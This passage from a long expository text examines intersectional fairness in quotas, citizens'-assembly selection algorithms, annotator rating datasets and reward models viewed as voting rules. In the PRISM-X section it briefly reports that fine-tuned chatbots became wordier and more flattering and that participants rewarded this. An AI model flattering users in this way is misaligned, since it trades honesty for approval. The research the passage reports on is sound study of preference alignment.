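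The bonuses in the last column follow from the proof. When half of the applicants get in, each group's cutoff is its average score, and these bonuses raise every average to 1. In practice, the university doesn't need to calculate them. With 2,000 applicants for 1,000 places, it can accept the 450 best white men, the 450 best white women, the 50 best Black men and the 50 best Black women.

Looking only at totals also affects whom people choose. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Carvalho and colleagues note that selecting a minority woman improves two totals at once, the one for women and the one for minorities. In Belgium and the Netherlands, parties that had to consider both gender and ethnicity put forward more ethnic minority women than ethnic minority men, which earlier research attributed to party leaders' strategy. In the Dutch parliament of 2013, white men and minority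 women had more than their share of seats, and white women and minority men had less. Carvalho and colleagues prove that with this pattern, separate adjustments for gender and ethnicity cannot bring all four groups closer to their shares. Minority women, who already have more than their share, would receive both the boost needed to help white women and the boost needed to help minority men.

The intersectional policy has its own difficulties, because people may misreport their identity and may never reach political agreement on a short list of traits. The theorem also does not address whether institutions should select by identity at all. The US Supreme Court ruled race-based college admissions unlawful in 2023.

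Developers face the same problem when they correct a pool of annotators with one weight for gender and another for age. Suppose a pool of 100 has 10 young women, 40 young men, 40 older women and 10 older men, while the four groups are equally large in the population. Half of the pool are women and half are young, so both totals match the population and every weight stays at 1. Young women have 10% of the influence instead of 25%. A separate weight for each combination of gender and age would correct this, if each combination has enough annotators.

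### Quotas when scores are biased

Carvalho and colleagues take representation as the goal. Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, consider an employer who wants the most capable people but unknowingly underrates some groups. The employer perceives each candidate's true value multiplied by a factor below 1 for each disadvantaged group the candidate belongs to. If the factors for two groups are 0.9 and 0.8, someone in both appears to have 72% of her true value. The researchers assume that true values have the same distribution in every group, and they measure success by the true value of the people selected, as a fraction of the best possible.

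A suitable minimum quota recovers almost all the value lost to bias when the pool is large and only one group is disadvantaged, but separate quotas cannot do this for two overlapping groups. Suppose 400 people apply for 200 jobs, with 100 each of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. True values in each group are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer is extremely biased against women and Black candidates but must hire at least 100 of each. The employer's preferred way to meet both quotas is to hire nearly all the Black women, who count toward both, and nearly all the white men. The people hired then have an average true value of about 0.5. Hiring the better half of each group would have given 0.75, so a third of the achievable value is lost.

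In this case, quotas of about 67 work better than quotas of 100. The employer still hires nearly all the white men, but also about 33 people from each of the other groups, which achieves about 8/9 of the best value. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that no pair of separate quotas can do better in a large pool with extreme bias. Their general theorem is much weaker. If the employer halves the perceived value of each group, the theorem guarantees only that separate quotas lose at least about 0.01%. It therefore shows that separate quotas always lose some value, but not that they lose much when bias is moderate.

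Minimum quotas on each intersection, set close to its share of the pool, recover nearly all the value as the pool grows. The employer discounts everyone within an intersection by the same factor, so the best people in it still rank highest within it. Whoever sets the quotas doesn't need to know how strong the bias is. This assumes that true values have the same distribution in every intersection, since otherwise the best selection would not be proportional.

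Carvalho and colleagues note that bias that multiplies in this way is also an exception to the theorem on separate score adjustments. Dividing women's scores by 0.9 and Black candidates' scores by 0.8 would undo the bias exactly. But this requires knowing both factors, whereas quotas on intersections require only a count of the candidates in each intersection.

### Caste and gender reservations in India

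India combines caste and gender quotas in public hiring. The central government reserves 15% of posts for the Scheduled Castes, the groups that the caste system once treated as untouchable, and further shares for other disadvantaged groups. Many states also reserve posts for women, applying this quota within each caste category rather than to the whole list.

A hypothetical state has nine posts to fill. It reserves three for the Scheduled Castes and leaves six open to everyone, and at least a third of the posts in each category must go to women.

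| | Scores | Posts without the women's quota | Posts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other men | 95, 93, 91, 89, 86 | 5 | 4 |
| Other women | 82, 78 | 0 | 1 |
| Scheduled Caste men | 88, 76, 74 | 3 | 2 |
| Scheduled Caste women | 80, 65 | 1 | 2 |

Without the women's quota, the six highest scorers take the open posts, including the Scheduled Caste man who scored 88. The reserved posts then go to the Scheduled Caste candidates who scored 80, 76 and 74.

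With the women's quota, two open posts go to the highest-scoring women, who have 82 and 80, and the other four go to the men with 95, 93, 91 and 89. The man with 88 now needs a reserved post. Another reserved post must go to a woman, so it goes to the only Scheduled Caste woman left, who has 65. The last reserved post goes to the man with 76, and the man with 74 gets none. Scheduled Caste candidates get four posts with or without the women's quota, and women get three instead of one, but Scheduled Caste men lose one. Carvalho and colleagues warn of the same danger with India's reserved legislative seats.

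The result also depends on whether the woman with 80 may take an open post. In *Saurav Yadav v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2020), India's Supreme Court ruled that women from reserved castes can compete for the open posts set aside for women. If the state kept those posts for other women, they would go to the women with 82 and 78. The woman with 80 would take a reserved post, and the woman with 65 would get no post. With the same quotas, one post would move from Scheduled Caste women to other women.

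This rule is partly intersectional. The women's quota applies within the reserved posts, so at least one post must go to a Scheduled Caste woman. It sets no such minimum for Scheduled Caste men or for other women.

### Drawing an assembly by lot

A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary residents who discuss a public question and make recommendations. If everyone agreed to serve, organizers could draw names at random, and every intersection of groups would get its share of seats on average. But *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that typically only 2% to 5% of the people contacted are willing (sortition is the selection of decision makers by lot). The volunteers also differ from the population; for example, highly educated people volunteer more often. Organizers therefore draw the panel from the volunteers under quotas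 for single features such as gender, age and region.

Flanigan and colleagues propose offsetting self-selection bias by making each pool member's chance of selection inversely proportional to her estimated chance of volunteering. A pool member with a 2% chance of volunteering is then two and a half times as likely to be selected as one with a 5% chance. If the estimates are right and the organizers send enough invitations, every resident has nearly the same overall chance of a seat. Every intersection of groups then gets close to its share of seats on average, though any one panel can still miss a small group.

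Quotas on every intersection would prevent such misses, but there are too many intersections. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) points out that six features with three values each produce over 700 groups. A panel of 40 has about one seat for every 18 of them. The size of a complex intersection in the population may also be unknown, and the pool may have no volunteer from it.

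Permanent assemblies with rotating members can spread representation over time. In an example from Kalaycı and Micha, four groups make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the population, and each panel has four members. The largest group gets two seats and the next largest gets one. The two smallest groups take turns with the last seat, so each has a member on every other panel.

### How varied the panels are

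Many different panels can usually meet quotas on single features, and the choice among them affects how well combinations of features are represented. Leximin, a widely used selection algorithm, first makes the lowest chance of selection for anyone in the pool as high as the quotas allow, then the next lowest, and so on. The usual way of computing it produces a lottery over relatively few panels.

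de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead give every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. In principle, organizers could do this by drawing random sets of volunteers until one happened to meet every quota, but that would take far too long. The algorithm, MaxEntropy, goes through the pool one person at a time. At each step it counts the valid ways to complete the panel with and without that person, and it includes her with a probability equal to the share of completions that contain her. When there are too many quotas to track, it handles some of them by counting and discards any finished panel that violates the rest. A variant aims for Leximin's selection chances but spreads the lottery over panels as evenly as those chances allow.

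Because nobody can check every intersection against the population, de Azevedo and Gölz measure diversity instead of proportionality:

- The vector count is the expected number of different combinations of features on the panel.
- Total correlation measures how far the mix of combinations is from what one would see if all features were independent.
- Normalized mutual information does this for two features at a time, by measuring how much one feature reveals about the other.

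For example, a panel of five young women and five older men has only two of the four possible combinations of age and gender. Knowing a member's gender reveals their age group, so the mutual information between age and gender is at its maximum. It would be zero if each of the four combinations had the same number of members.

The data came from 86 real selection problems, mostly supplied by organizations in Britain, Canada and Australia. MaxEntropy could produce a panel for 78 of them. The comparison of diversity covers the 39 for which every algorithm worked, with all measures rescaled to make them comparable:

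| | Vector count (higher is more diverse) | Total correlation (lower is more diverse) | Median mutual information (lower is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEntropy | 0.914 | 0.599 | 0.143 |
| Leximin, usual method | 0.823 | 0.655 | 0.168 |
| Leximin, most random version | 0.910 | 0.601 | 0.145 |
| Legacy, an older heuristic | 0.908 | 0.602 | 0.146 |

Leximin's usual method does worst on all three measures. The more random version targets the same chances and does about as well as MaxEntropy, so the pursuit of equal chances is not the cause. The older heuristic also does nearly as well, so the results suggest a flaw in how organizers compute Leximin more than a special strength of MaxEntropy.

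MaxEntropy treats individuals less equally than Leximin. Across 47 pools, the volunteer least likely to be selected had an average selection chance of 3.4% under MaxEntropy and 8.0% under Leximin. In the median pool, the figures were 0.8% and 5.2%.

De Azevedo and Gölz also removed the quotas for one feature at a time and checked how often the panels still met those quotas. With Leximin's usual method, the chance was often exactly zero, because none of the few panels it could select met them. MaxEntropy gives every valid panel some chance of selection, so the chance of meeting them is never zero, though it may be tiny.

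More diversity on these measures does not always mean better representation. If older people in a region tend to be less educated, a panel with no correlation between age and education would misrepresent the region.

### Protecting coalitions by closeness

Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, assume that one can measure how far apart any two people are, for example by comparing their age, income and education, so they don't need to list intersections. A 30-year-old single Black woman on a low income may feel close to a 35-year-old married Black woman on a medium income, although they belong to different intersections.

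A panel of k members from a population of n is proportional if no coalition has a justified complaint. A coalition of s people deserves s · k/n seats, rounded down. It has a justified complaint if it could fill that many seats so that every member would be closer to her nearest representative than she is now. A panel with no such coalition is in the core, a standard concept in the study of committees. Like justified representation, the core protects unnamed coalitions as well as named ones.

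A purely random draw can violate it badly. Suppose four of twelve residents live in a village, eight live in a town, and people feel represented only by their neighbors. A random panel of three is all villagers about 2% of the time, although the townspeople deserve two seats.

FairGreedyCapture, Ebadian and Micha's algorithm, gives each of the twelve people the same 3/12, or one-quarter, chance of selection. The four villagers' chances add up to one seat and the eight townspeople's add up to two, so the algorithm always draws one villager and two townspeople.

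The algorithm starts by giving each of the n people a k/n chance of selection, where k is the number of seats. It draws a circle around each person and enlarges all the circles at the same speed. Whenever the people in a circle have unused chances that add up to 1, the algorithm takes that amount from them and turns it into a seat, until there are k seats. One person's chance may be spread over several seats, so the algorithm uses the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem about matrices to find a lottery over whole panels. Each panel has one person for each seat, nobody appears twice, and everybody's chance of selection is exactly k/n.

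A panel that draws no complaints does not always exist, so the guarantee is approximate. No coalition can use the seats it deserves to bring every member more than six times closer to her nearest representative. The same holds for the second-nearest representative, the third-nearest and so on, which matters to people who want several panel members like themselves.

A factor of six is a loose guarantee. For example, if distance is the difference in age and a coalition entitled to one seat could choose someone within two years of all its members, the guarantee still allows a panel on which only one member has a representative within 12 years. Ebadian and Micha prove that no algorithm that gives everyone an equal chance of selection can guarantee a factor below two. An earlier algorithm that ignores equal chances achieves about 2.42 for the nearest representative. The new method keeps chances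 equal, but the best known guarantee with equal chances is weaker than the best known without them.

The equal chances also require that the organizers can draw from the whole population. If they depend on volunteers, Ebadian and Micha suggest building the circles from population data and then treating each one as a quota. This would also let the organizers add ordinary quotas, which may be necessary because an all-male panel could satisfy the core even if half the population were women.

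In experiments with two demographic datasets, Ebadian and Micha found that random draws did reasonably well when people were spread out. The draws often failed badly when people formed tight clusters and wanted only a few representatives close to them. All these results depend on a measure of distance between people, which someone has to choose. If that measure gives age a lot of weight and leaves out opinions, the algorithm protects age groups but not groups of people who share an opinion.

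### Whom people feel represented by

Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, asked people in the UK to make such judgments of closeness. Respondents described themselves, then repeatedly chose which of two invented assembly members would represent them better, "as someone who shares a similar background, experiences and concerns". Each profile gave gender, age, ethnicity, disability status, education, region and type of area.

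In one survey, 1,151 people each made five choices for a general assembly and five for an assembly on climate change. The profiles also showed political party for the general assembly and concern about the climate for the climate assembly. In another survey, 576 people each made ten choices for a climate assembly, from profiles that showed both party and climate concern. Each attribute matched the respondent's own half the time, so the researchers could estimate how much a mismatch lowered a candidate's chance of being chosen, averaged over the other attributes.

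Party had by far the largest effect for the general assembly. For the climate assembly, climate concern mattered most when respondents didn't see party, but party mattered more when they saw both. Demographic traits had smaller effects, which varied among respondents. For the general assembly, being from a different age group than the respondent lowered a candidate's chance by 21 percentage points among respondents aged 16 to 29 and by 10 to 12 points among older ones. Being of a different gender lowered it by 12 points among women and 5 among men. Kalayci and colleagues treat these subgroup comparisons as exploratory.

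The choices also test whether a single distance can describe how people judge representation. For the general assembly, a distance with one weight per attribute correctly predicted 72.5% of the choices made by people whose answers were not used to fit it. A far more complex model, in which the weights depended on the respondent's own traits, correctly predicted 73.8%. Predictions based on party alone were correct 63.4% of the time.

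A shared distance is a fair approximation, but it misses some patterns. People who were very concerned about the climate strongly preferred candidates who were also very concerned. People who were fairly concerned had no comparable preference for fairly concerned candidates over more concerned ones. A distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot reproduce this asymmetry.

If opinions matter so much, organizers might hope that demographic quotas will balance them indirectly. Kalayci and colleagues tested this by drawing panels of 40 from the 1,151 respondents, 250 for each set of quotas. They compared the panel's distribution of climate concern with that of all the respondents. Their measure of error is the share of seats that would have to change hands to make the two match:

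| Quotas | Average error | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random draw) | 9.4% | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic traits | 9.5% | 3.8 |
| Demographic traits and party | 9.1% | 3.6 |
| Demographic traits, party and climate concern | 3.5% | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas did no better than chance. Adding party to the quotas helped very little, although party and climate concern were moderately correlated. Only a quota on climate concern itself made a large difference. Results were similar with other panel sizes and with stricter or looser quotas. The evidence comes from one topic and one set of British volunteers. Results might differ on a topic where demographic groups disagree more sharply.

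Kalayci and colleagues mention a recent attempt to use sortition in weighting the preference data that trains language models. Their results suggest that balancing annotators by age, gender and region would not by itself balance their opinions. Developers also cannot set a quota for opinions on every topic, since users may ask about anything, but they can recruit far more than 40 people. Chance errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so a random draw of 1,000 would differ from the pool's distribution of climate concern by only about 2%. A larger draw would not correct differences between the pool and the public, which these experiments did not measure.

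## Rating datasets: does disagreement follow overlapping identities?

Quotas and weights for annotators are based on the assumption that people who share a combination of traits tend to make similar judgments. Researchers cannot test this with ordinary preference data, which doesn't record who made each choice, but a few research datasets include that information.

### Who rated what

DICES is a collection of short conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In the smaller of its two parts, every rater judged every conversation. For this part, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) aimed for ten Americans in each of 12 combinations of age group and race. They recruited 123 raters and dropped 19 for careless work. A rater is counted as judging a conversation unsafe if they answer "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation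 and similar problems.

PRISM covers far more countries. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people to write their own prompts and rate up to four models' answers on a sliding scale. Some participants returned two years later for a follow-up, which Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *PRISM-X*. DIVE, a dataset on generated images, comes from *Whose View of Safety?* by Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), who recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity.

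| | People | Items | Judgments | Recruitment | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, larger part | 173 | 990 conversations | 60–70 per conversation | US and India, both genders | Country, gender, race, age |
| DICES, smaller part | 104 after exclusions | 350 conversations | 36,400 | US, by age and race | Gender, race, age |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 8,011 conversations | 68,371 | Online; census-matched samples of 300 in the UK and the US, 33 other national samples | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, work, country, stated values |
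| DIVE | 637 | 1,000 images with prompts | about 32,000 | Online, equal numbers per combination | Gender, age, ethnicity |
| PRISM-X | 530 | 8,473 conversations | 67,821 | Returning PRISM participants | As in PRISM |

Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) is larger, with almost 200,000 comparisons from annotators in five countries. Meta had found that the answers models usually generate for comparison are too similar to show how people's values differ, so it prompted for more varied ones.

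In DICES and DIVE, many people judge the same item, so disagreement is directly visible. But in PRISM, two people who give different ratings have usually rated answers to different prompts.

### An intersectional effect in a regression

In one DICES conversation, the chatbot replies cheerfully to a joke about a "lynching tree". Of the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) open *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* with this example, then look for similar patterns across all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters.

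They use a multilevel model, a regression that allows for the fact that ratings come in clusters. Each rating depends on a hidden score for how unsafe the conversation seems to the rater:

score = race effect + gender effect + race-by-gender effect + other traits + rater's own strictness + conversation's own severity + noise.

Two thresholds turn the score into "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe". The intersectional race-by-gender effect lets the gap between women and men differ by race. Without it, the gap would have to be the same for every race, as it is when race and gender get separate score bonuses.

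The estimated gaps differ a lot. The last column converts them into probabilities for a conversation that a typical man of the same race would call unsafe 30% of the time:

| | Women's score minus men's | Chance that a typical woman says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.24 | 39% |
| South Asian | 0.24 + 0.45 = 0.69 | 57% |
| East Asian | 0.24 − 0.77 = −0.52 | 15% |

A model with only separate effects for race and gender would miss the reversal among East Asian raters. But the estimates are imprecise because the data include only 24 East Asian and 46 South Asian raters. The 95% interval for the East Asian interaction runs from −1.46 to −0.08, and the South Asian one, from −0.14 to 1.04, includes zero. Homan and colleagues also report that low education is associated with much stricter ratings among Indigenous raters, but this estimate is based on ten raters and its interval is consistent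 with no effect.

(They also describe East Asian women as 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. That percentage comes from the interaction term alone and reads it as an odds ratio, which this kind of model does not produce.)

Two raters with identical recorded traits would differ by more, on average, than the largest race-by-gender effect. After the model accounts for demographics, raters' strictness still has a standard deviation of about 0.81 (the paper reports its exponential, 2.25), which implies an average difference of about 0.9 between two such raters. For example, the men in the table have a 30% chance of saying "unsafe". A man of the same race who is one standard deviation stricter than average would say it 61% of the time, and one who is one standard deviation more lenient would say it 9% of the time.

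Adding the interactions also barely improved predictions. The model's expected accuracy on new ratings, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose from −47,374 to −47,349. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions predict about equally well but defend the intersectional one for the detail it provides.

### Constituencies of identity or of opinion

One could conclude from DICES that demographics matter or that they hardly matter, depending on whether one looks at averages or at people.

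Averages matter because developers usually label an item by a vote among a few raters. If five White raters each had a 36% chance of calling the lynching conversation unsafe, a majority would do so 25% of the time. If five Black raters each had a 70% chance, a majority would call it unsafe 84% of the time. So the racial makeup of a small panel can determine the label, even though both groups are divided. This single conversation was picked for its contrast, but Rastogi and colleagues tested the effect more systematically with simulated panels of five. For each of three groups (South Asian, Latino and Black raters), they found 24 to 28 of 450 images concerning bias that the group would probably flag and everyone else would probably pass.

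DIVE also tests directly whether people in narrower groups agree more. It divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with outsiders, so a score of 1 means that membership makes no difference. Black raters scored 1.12 and Generation Z (aged 18 to 27) scored 1.04, but Black raters from Generation Z scored 1.39 and Black millennials 1.30. This is good evidence that an intersection can be more cohesive than either of the groups it combines, but these were the only two of 31 two-trait combinations in the main results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Combinations of gender and age showed no such effect.

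Even with these ratios, there is plenty of disagreement within groups. Overall agreement in DIVE was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers selected images that had divided earlier raters. Knowing a person's group is also not enough to predict their rating. A randomly chosen woman has a 55% chance of rating an image as more harmful to herself than a randomly chosen man rates it to himself, compared with 50% if gender made no difference. The chance is 57% for a Black and a White rater, and 50.3% for the two age groups furthest apart.

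This doesn't mean that raters' opinions would predict their ratings better. Some of the leftover variation in DICES comes from raters holding different values, some from raters who say "unsafe" more readily about everything, and some from carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere disagreement from noise needs more work. DICES and DIVE also didn't record raters' political opinions, so they can't be used to test whether opinion predicts ratings better than race or age. The British survey on citizens' assemblies did compare party with demographic traits, and party mattered far more than any of them, but its respondents were choosing representatives, not rating a chatbot's answers.

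In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared four versions of a Llama model: the original, one given a description of the user, one fine-tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and one fine-tuned to learn each person's tastes from their own ratings. Participants talked to all four without knowing which was which. Both fine-tuned versions beat the original and the one given a description. Adding a summary of the person's past conversations and ratings to a demographic description made little difference. The personalized version was only slightly better than the pooled one.

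This could mean that people's tastes in chatbot answers differ less than their opinions do, or that about 46 ratings per person, spread over unrelated topics, are too few to learn from. Fine-tuning also made the models wordier and more flattering, which most participants rewarded. A shared liking for flattery could easily hide differences over religion or politics.

Demographic groups therefore seem useful for deciding whom to recruit and for checking afterward whether some group was regularly outvoted, but they are a poor basis for assuming what a member wants. Wu and Bodhwani similarly treat demographic labels as tools for defining and auditing a population, not as evidence that a group has a single viewpoint. Identifying a constituency that shares a judgment requires asking people for their judgments.

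### Three people per intersection

Asking them runs into arithmetic. Suppose developers record five attributes with 2, 4, 5, 3 and 4 categories. That makes 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 480 intersections, so 1,500 annotators, as many as in PRISM, average about three in each. If a group splits evenly on a question, the 95% margin of error for its share is roughly 0.98/√n, where n is the number of members asked:

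| Attributes combined | Groups | People per group | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,500 | ±2.5 points |
| One | 2 | 750 | ±3.6 |
| Two | 8 | 188 | ±7.2 |
| Three | 40 | 38 | ±16 |
| Four | 120 | 12.5 | ±28 |
| Five | 480 | 3.1 | ±55 |

The last figure is meaningless as a margin, since no share can be 55 points above 50%. An exact calculation hardly helps, because if two of three people prefer a response, the group's true support could still be anywhere from 9% to 99%. If a group is evenly split, three members drawn at random will all agree a quarter of the time, so about 120 of 480 evenly split intersections would look unanimous.

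These numbers also assume that annotators are spread evenly. With random recruitment from intersections of equal size, about 21 of the 480 would have no annotators, and real intersections are far from equal. Reducing every margin of error to 10 points would take about 96 people per intersection, or 46,000 in total, all judging the same question. DIVE, with its 30 deliberately balanced intersections, averages just over one rating per intersection per image. Researchers can use it to estimate how strict young Black women are across many images, but not what they think of a particular image.

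Statisticians usually respond with partial pooling, which combines an intersection's own data with a prediction from its broader groups. The weight on the intersection's own data is n/(n + σ²/τ²), where n is the number of respondents, σ² is the variance among the intersection's members and τ² is the variance of true intersectional effects. For an evenly split yes-or-no question, σ² is 0.25. If intersections typically differ from the prediction by 10 points, τ² is 0.01, and data from three respondents get a weight of 3/28, or 11%. The estimate is much more stable, but 89% of it comes from other people. Quotas can add respondents from the least-sampled intersections, and methods that learn for many overlapping groups at once avoid splitting the data, but neither can reveal opinions that nobody was asked about.

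### Spending a limited budget

If human judgments are scarce, developers have to decide whose to collect. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) assume that a language model first guesses every person's preferences from a written profile, or persona. The developers can then collect the true answers for a fraction of the comparisons and use the guesses for the rest.

A persona's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of its labels, with no error where the true answer is known. The developers' aim is to maximize a weighted sum of these utilities after passing each through a curve. They can set two priorities. One, γ, is how much more the members of a chosen target group count. The other, ρ, controls how much extra a gain counts when it goes to someone whose preferences the labels currently get wrong. The value of buying one answer is then approximately proportional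 to

expected error removed × persona's weight × (persona's utility + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).

At ρ = 1 the last factor disappears. At ρ = −5, an answer from a persona with a utility of 0.77 counts about 1.6 times as much as an equally informative one from a persona with a utility of 0.87. If the second persona belongs to a target group that counts double, her answer still comes first.

The error is unknown until the answer is collected, so the method, called WAPA, estimates it with three stronger models. Suppose the first model gives a 90% chance that a persona prefers response A, and the stronger models average 30%. The expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. If the first model gave 50%, the expected error would be 0.25 whatever the stronger models predicted. WAPA therefore looks for confident guesses that differ from the stronger models' predictions, whereas a more common approach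 looks for uncertain guesses. It collects one answer at a time and updates that persona's utility after each. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure maximizes the estimated objective exactly.

They also prove that if minimum utilities for several groups are achievable together within the budget, some set of group weights leads to an allocation that meets them all, whereas maximizing the plain average may not. The proof assumes that each person belongs to only one group, so it does not cover separate minimums for overlapping groups such as women, young people and rural residents. Using intersections as the groups would satisfy the assumption but would require setting 480 minimums in the example above.

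The main experiments use four collections of personas with synthetic preferences, so the "human" answers were themselves artificial. With a budget of 20% of the comparisons and a random tenth of personas as the target group, label quality for the African collection was as follows (utilities × 100):

| | All personas | Worst-represented tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers bought | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
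| Bought at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, no priorities | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, γ = 2 and ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Favoring the target group left everyone else only slightly worse off here. With γ = 2 but ρ = 1, the target group, a tenth of the total, received more than a third of the budget, and the worst-represented personas lost more.

Ding and colleagues then trained policies on the labels. With γ = 2 and ρ = −5, WAPA closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average accuracy between a policy trained only on guesses and one trained only on true answers. Collecting true answers where the first model was least certain, under the same priorities, closed 40% to 49% of the gap. Thirteen people ranked written responses by how well they suited a persona, and they preferred WAPA's responses to those produced by collecting answers at random, though none of them was the person described.

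The priorities had much less effect on the policies. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied them, no accuracy measure for the personas used in training changed by more than 0.13 points across four settings, while replacing random buying with WAPA gained at least 0.37 points. Doubling the target group's weight at ρ = 1 had improved that group's labels by 9 to 10 points, but almost none of that improvement carried over to the trained model.

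## The standard reward model as a voting rule

Fitting the standard reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons is an estimation problem. When annotators disagree, it is also a voting rule, which voting theorists studied long before language models existed.

### Bradley–Terry scores and the Borda count

Take one prompt and a fixed list of responses. Suppose that each response can have any score, whatever the others get, and that annotators compare every pair equally often. Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the Bradley–Terry model's probability that a response with a lead of t wins. At the best-fitting scores, a tiny change in any one score leaves the total loss unchanged. Setting that slope to zero gives, for each response y,

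sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum of P(y ≻ z),

where both sums run over y's rivals z. The right-hand side is y's Borda score (the average probability that annotators prefer it to a random rival) times the number of rivals. Now add σ(0) = 1/2 to the left-hand side, as if y also competed against itself. The left-hand side becomes the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, with t = r(y). That is the same function for every response, and it rises with t. One response therefore scores higher than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo, who published it decades before Bradley and Terry.

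In the earlier question about car-free streets, suppose 60% of annotators rank broad expansion first, exemptions second and the present rules last. The other 40% rank exemptions first, the present rules second and broad expansion last.

| | Preferred to broad expansion | Preferred to exemptions | Preferred to present rules | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad expansion | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
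| Exemptions | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| Present rules | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

A majority of annotators rank broad expansion first, so it is the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each rival. But exemptions get the highest score because nobody ranks them last. The fitted model predicts that 58% of annotators would choose exemptions over broad expansion, but only 40% would. If the starting model gives all three responses equal probability and β = 0.1, the trained policy recommends exemptions about 95% of the time.

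Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable responses, which its critics see as a bias toward bland answers. Here it helps the minority, but only because the present rules are among the responses compared. If annotators had compared only the other two responses, broad expansion would have won 60–40.

Many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before training and discard the vote shares. Every P(y ≻ z) is then 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score becomes the fraction of its rivals that it beats. Ranking responses by their number of majority wins is Copeland's rule. Broad expansion has two wins, exemptions have one and the present rules have none, so the majority's favorite now comes first. A 51–49 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. (If the majority votes contain no cycle, the best-fitting scores are infinitely far apart, and developers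 need a penalty or a limit on training to keep them finite.)

The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which language models often produce. If three reworded copies of the broad-expansion answer are added to the pool, and annotators are evenly split between any two of its four versions, each version has a Borda score of 0.54 and exemptions have 0.52. The winner changes even though no annotator's opinion has. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that requires choosing a measure of similarity between responses. It weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other in the pool. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights, so the four versions together count for about as much as the original did alone. With a small penalty on large scores, adding a near-duplicate then barely changes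 the scores, provided that similar responses get similar votes.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concluded that there is "no unique voting protocol" for aligning AI systems democratically.

In Mishra's example, 30% of annotators rank three outputs ABC, 45% rank them BCA and 25% rank them CAB. B has the most first places, but the majorities form a cycle, since 55% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. The standard reward model still ranks the outputs by their Borda scores, which are 0.60 for B, 0.475 for C and 0.425 for A, and it counts every annotator equally. But B ranks above A only because C is in the pool, which violates independence, one of Arrow's conditions.

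Several voting rules treat annotators equally, which is consistent with the theorem. Developers have to choose between them, so Mishra's practical proposal that they disclose their voting rule seems sound.

Dai and Fleisig list several differences between reward modeling and an election, but most of them don't prevent Arrow's theorem from applying. The supply of possible responses is unlimited, but the theorem needs only three. Annotators give a few comparisons instead of full rankings, which leaves a rule with less information. The output is a set of scores, but scores imply a ranking, and Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds even for rules that choose only a winner. Annotators are a sample from a larger population, but *Representative Social Choice* (2024) proves versions of Arrow's theorem for that setting too.

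Restricting people's preferences could prevent majority cycles. Dai and Fleisig suppose that each person scores a text by a weighted sum of its features. With a single feature, there would be only two possible rankings, one the reverse of the other, and majorities could never form a cycle. With two features, cycles are possible again, because different weights can produce all six rankings of any three responses whose feature values do not lie on a line.

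The differences matter more for deciding which conditions are worth having. Dai and Fleisig restate unanimity so that it covers responses nobody has compared and people nobody has asked, and so that tiny preferences need not count. They also restate Condorcet consistency, but their version compares average utilities instead of the number of people who prefer each response, which is a large change for minorities. If 30% of people gain 3 from a response and 70% lose 1, average utility rises even though most people oppose the response.

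Cycles in majority preferences cause a simpler problem, separate from independence. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that scores can reproduce every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, any ranking must overrule at least one of them.

Mishra also uses Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule that works for all preferences can both respect unanimity and let at least two people decide matters private to them. Mishra's example contains no conflict, because one of its outputs respects both people's rights and no alternative is better for both. There is a conflict in a variation on Sen's original example, in which a model could make crude jokes to Ann only, to Bob only or to neither. Ann would prefer neither, but would rather hear the jokes herself than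 have Bob enjoy them. Bob would most like Ann to hear them, and would rather hear them himself than have nobody hear them.

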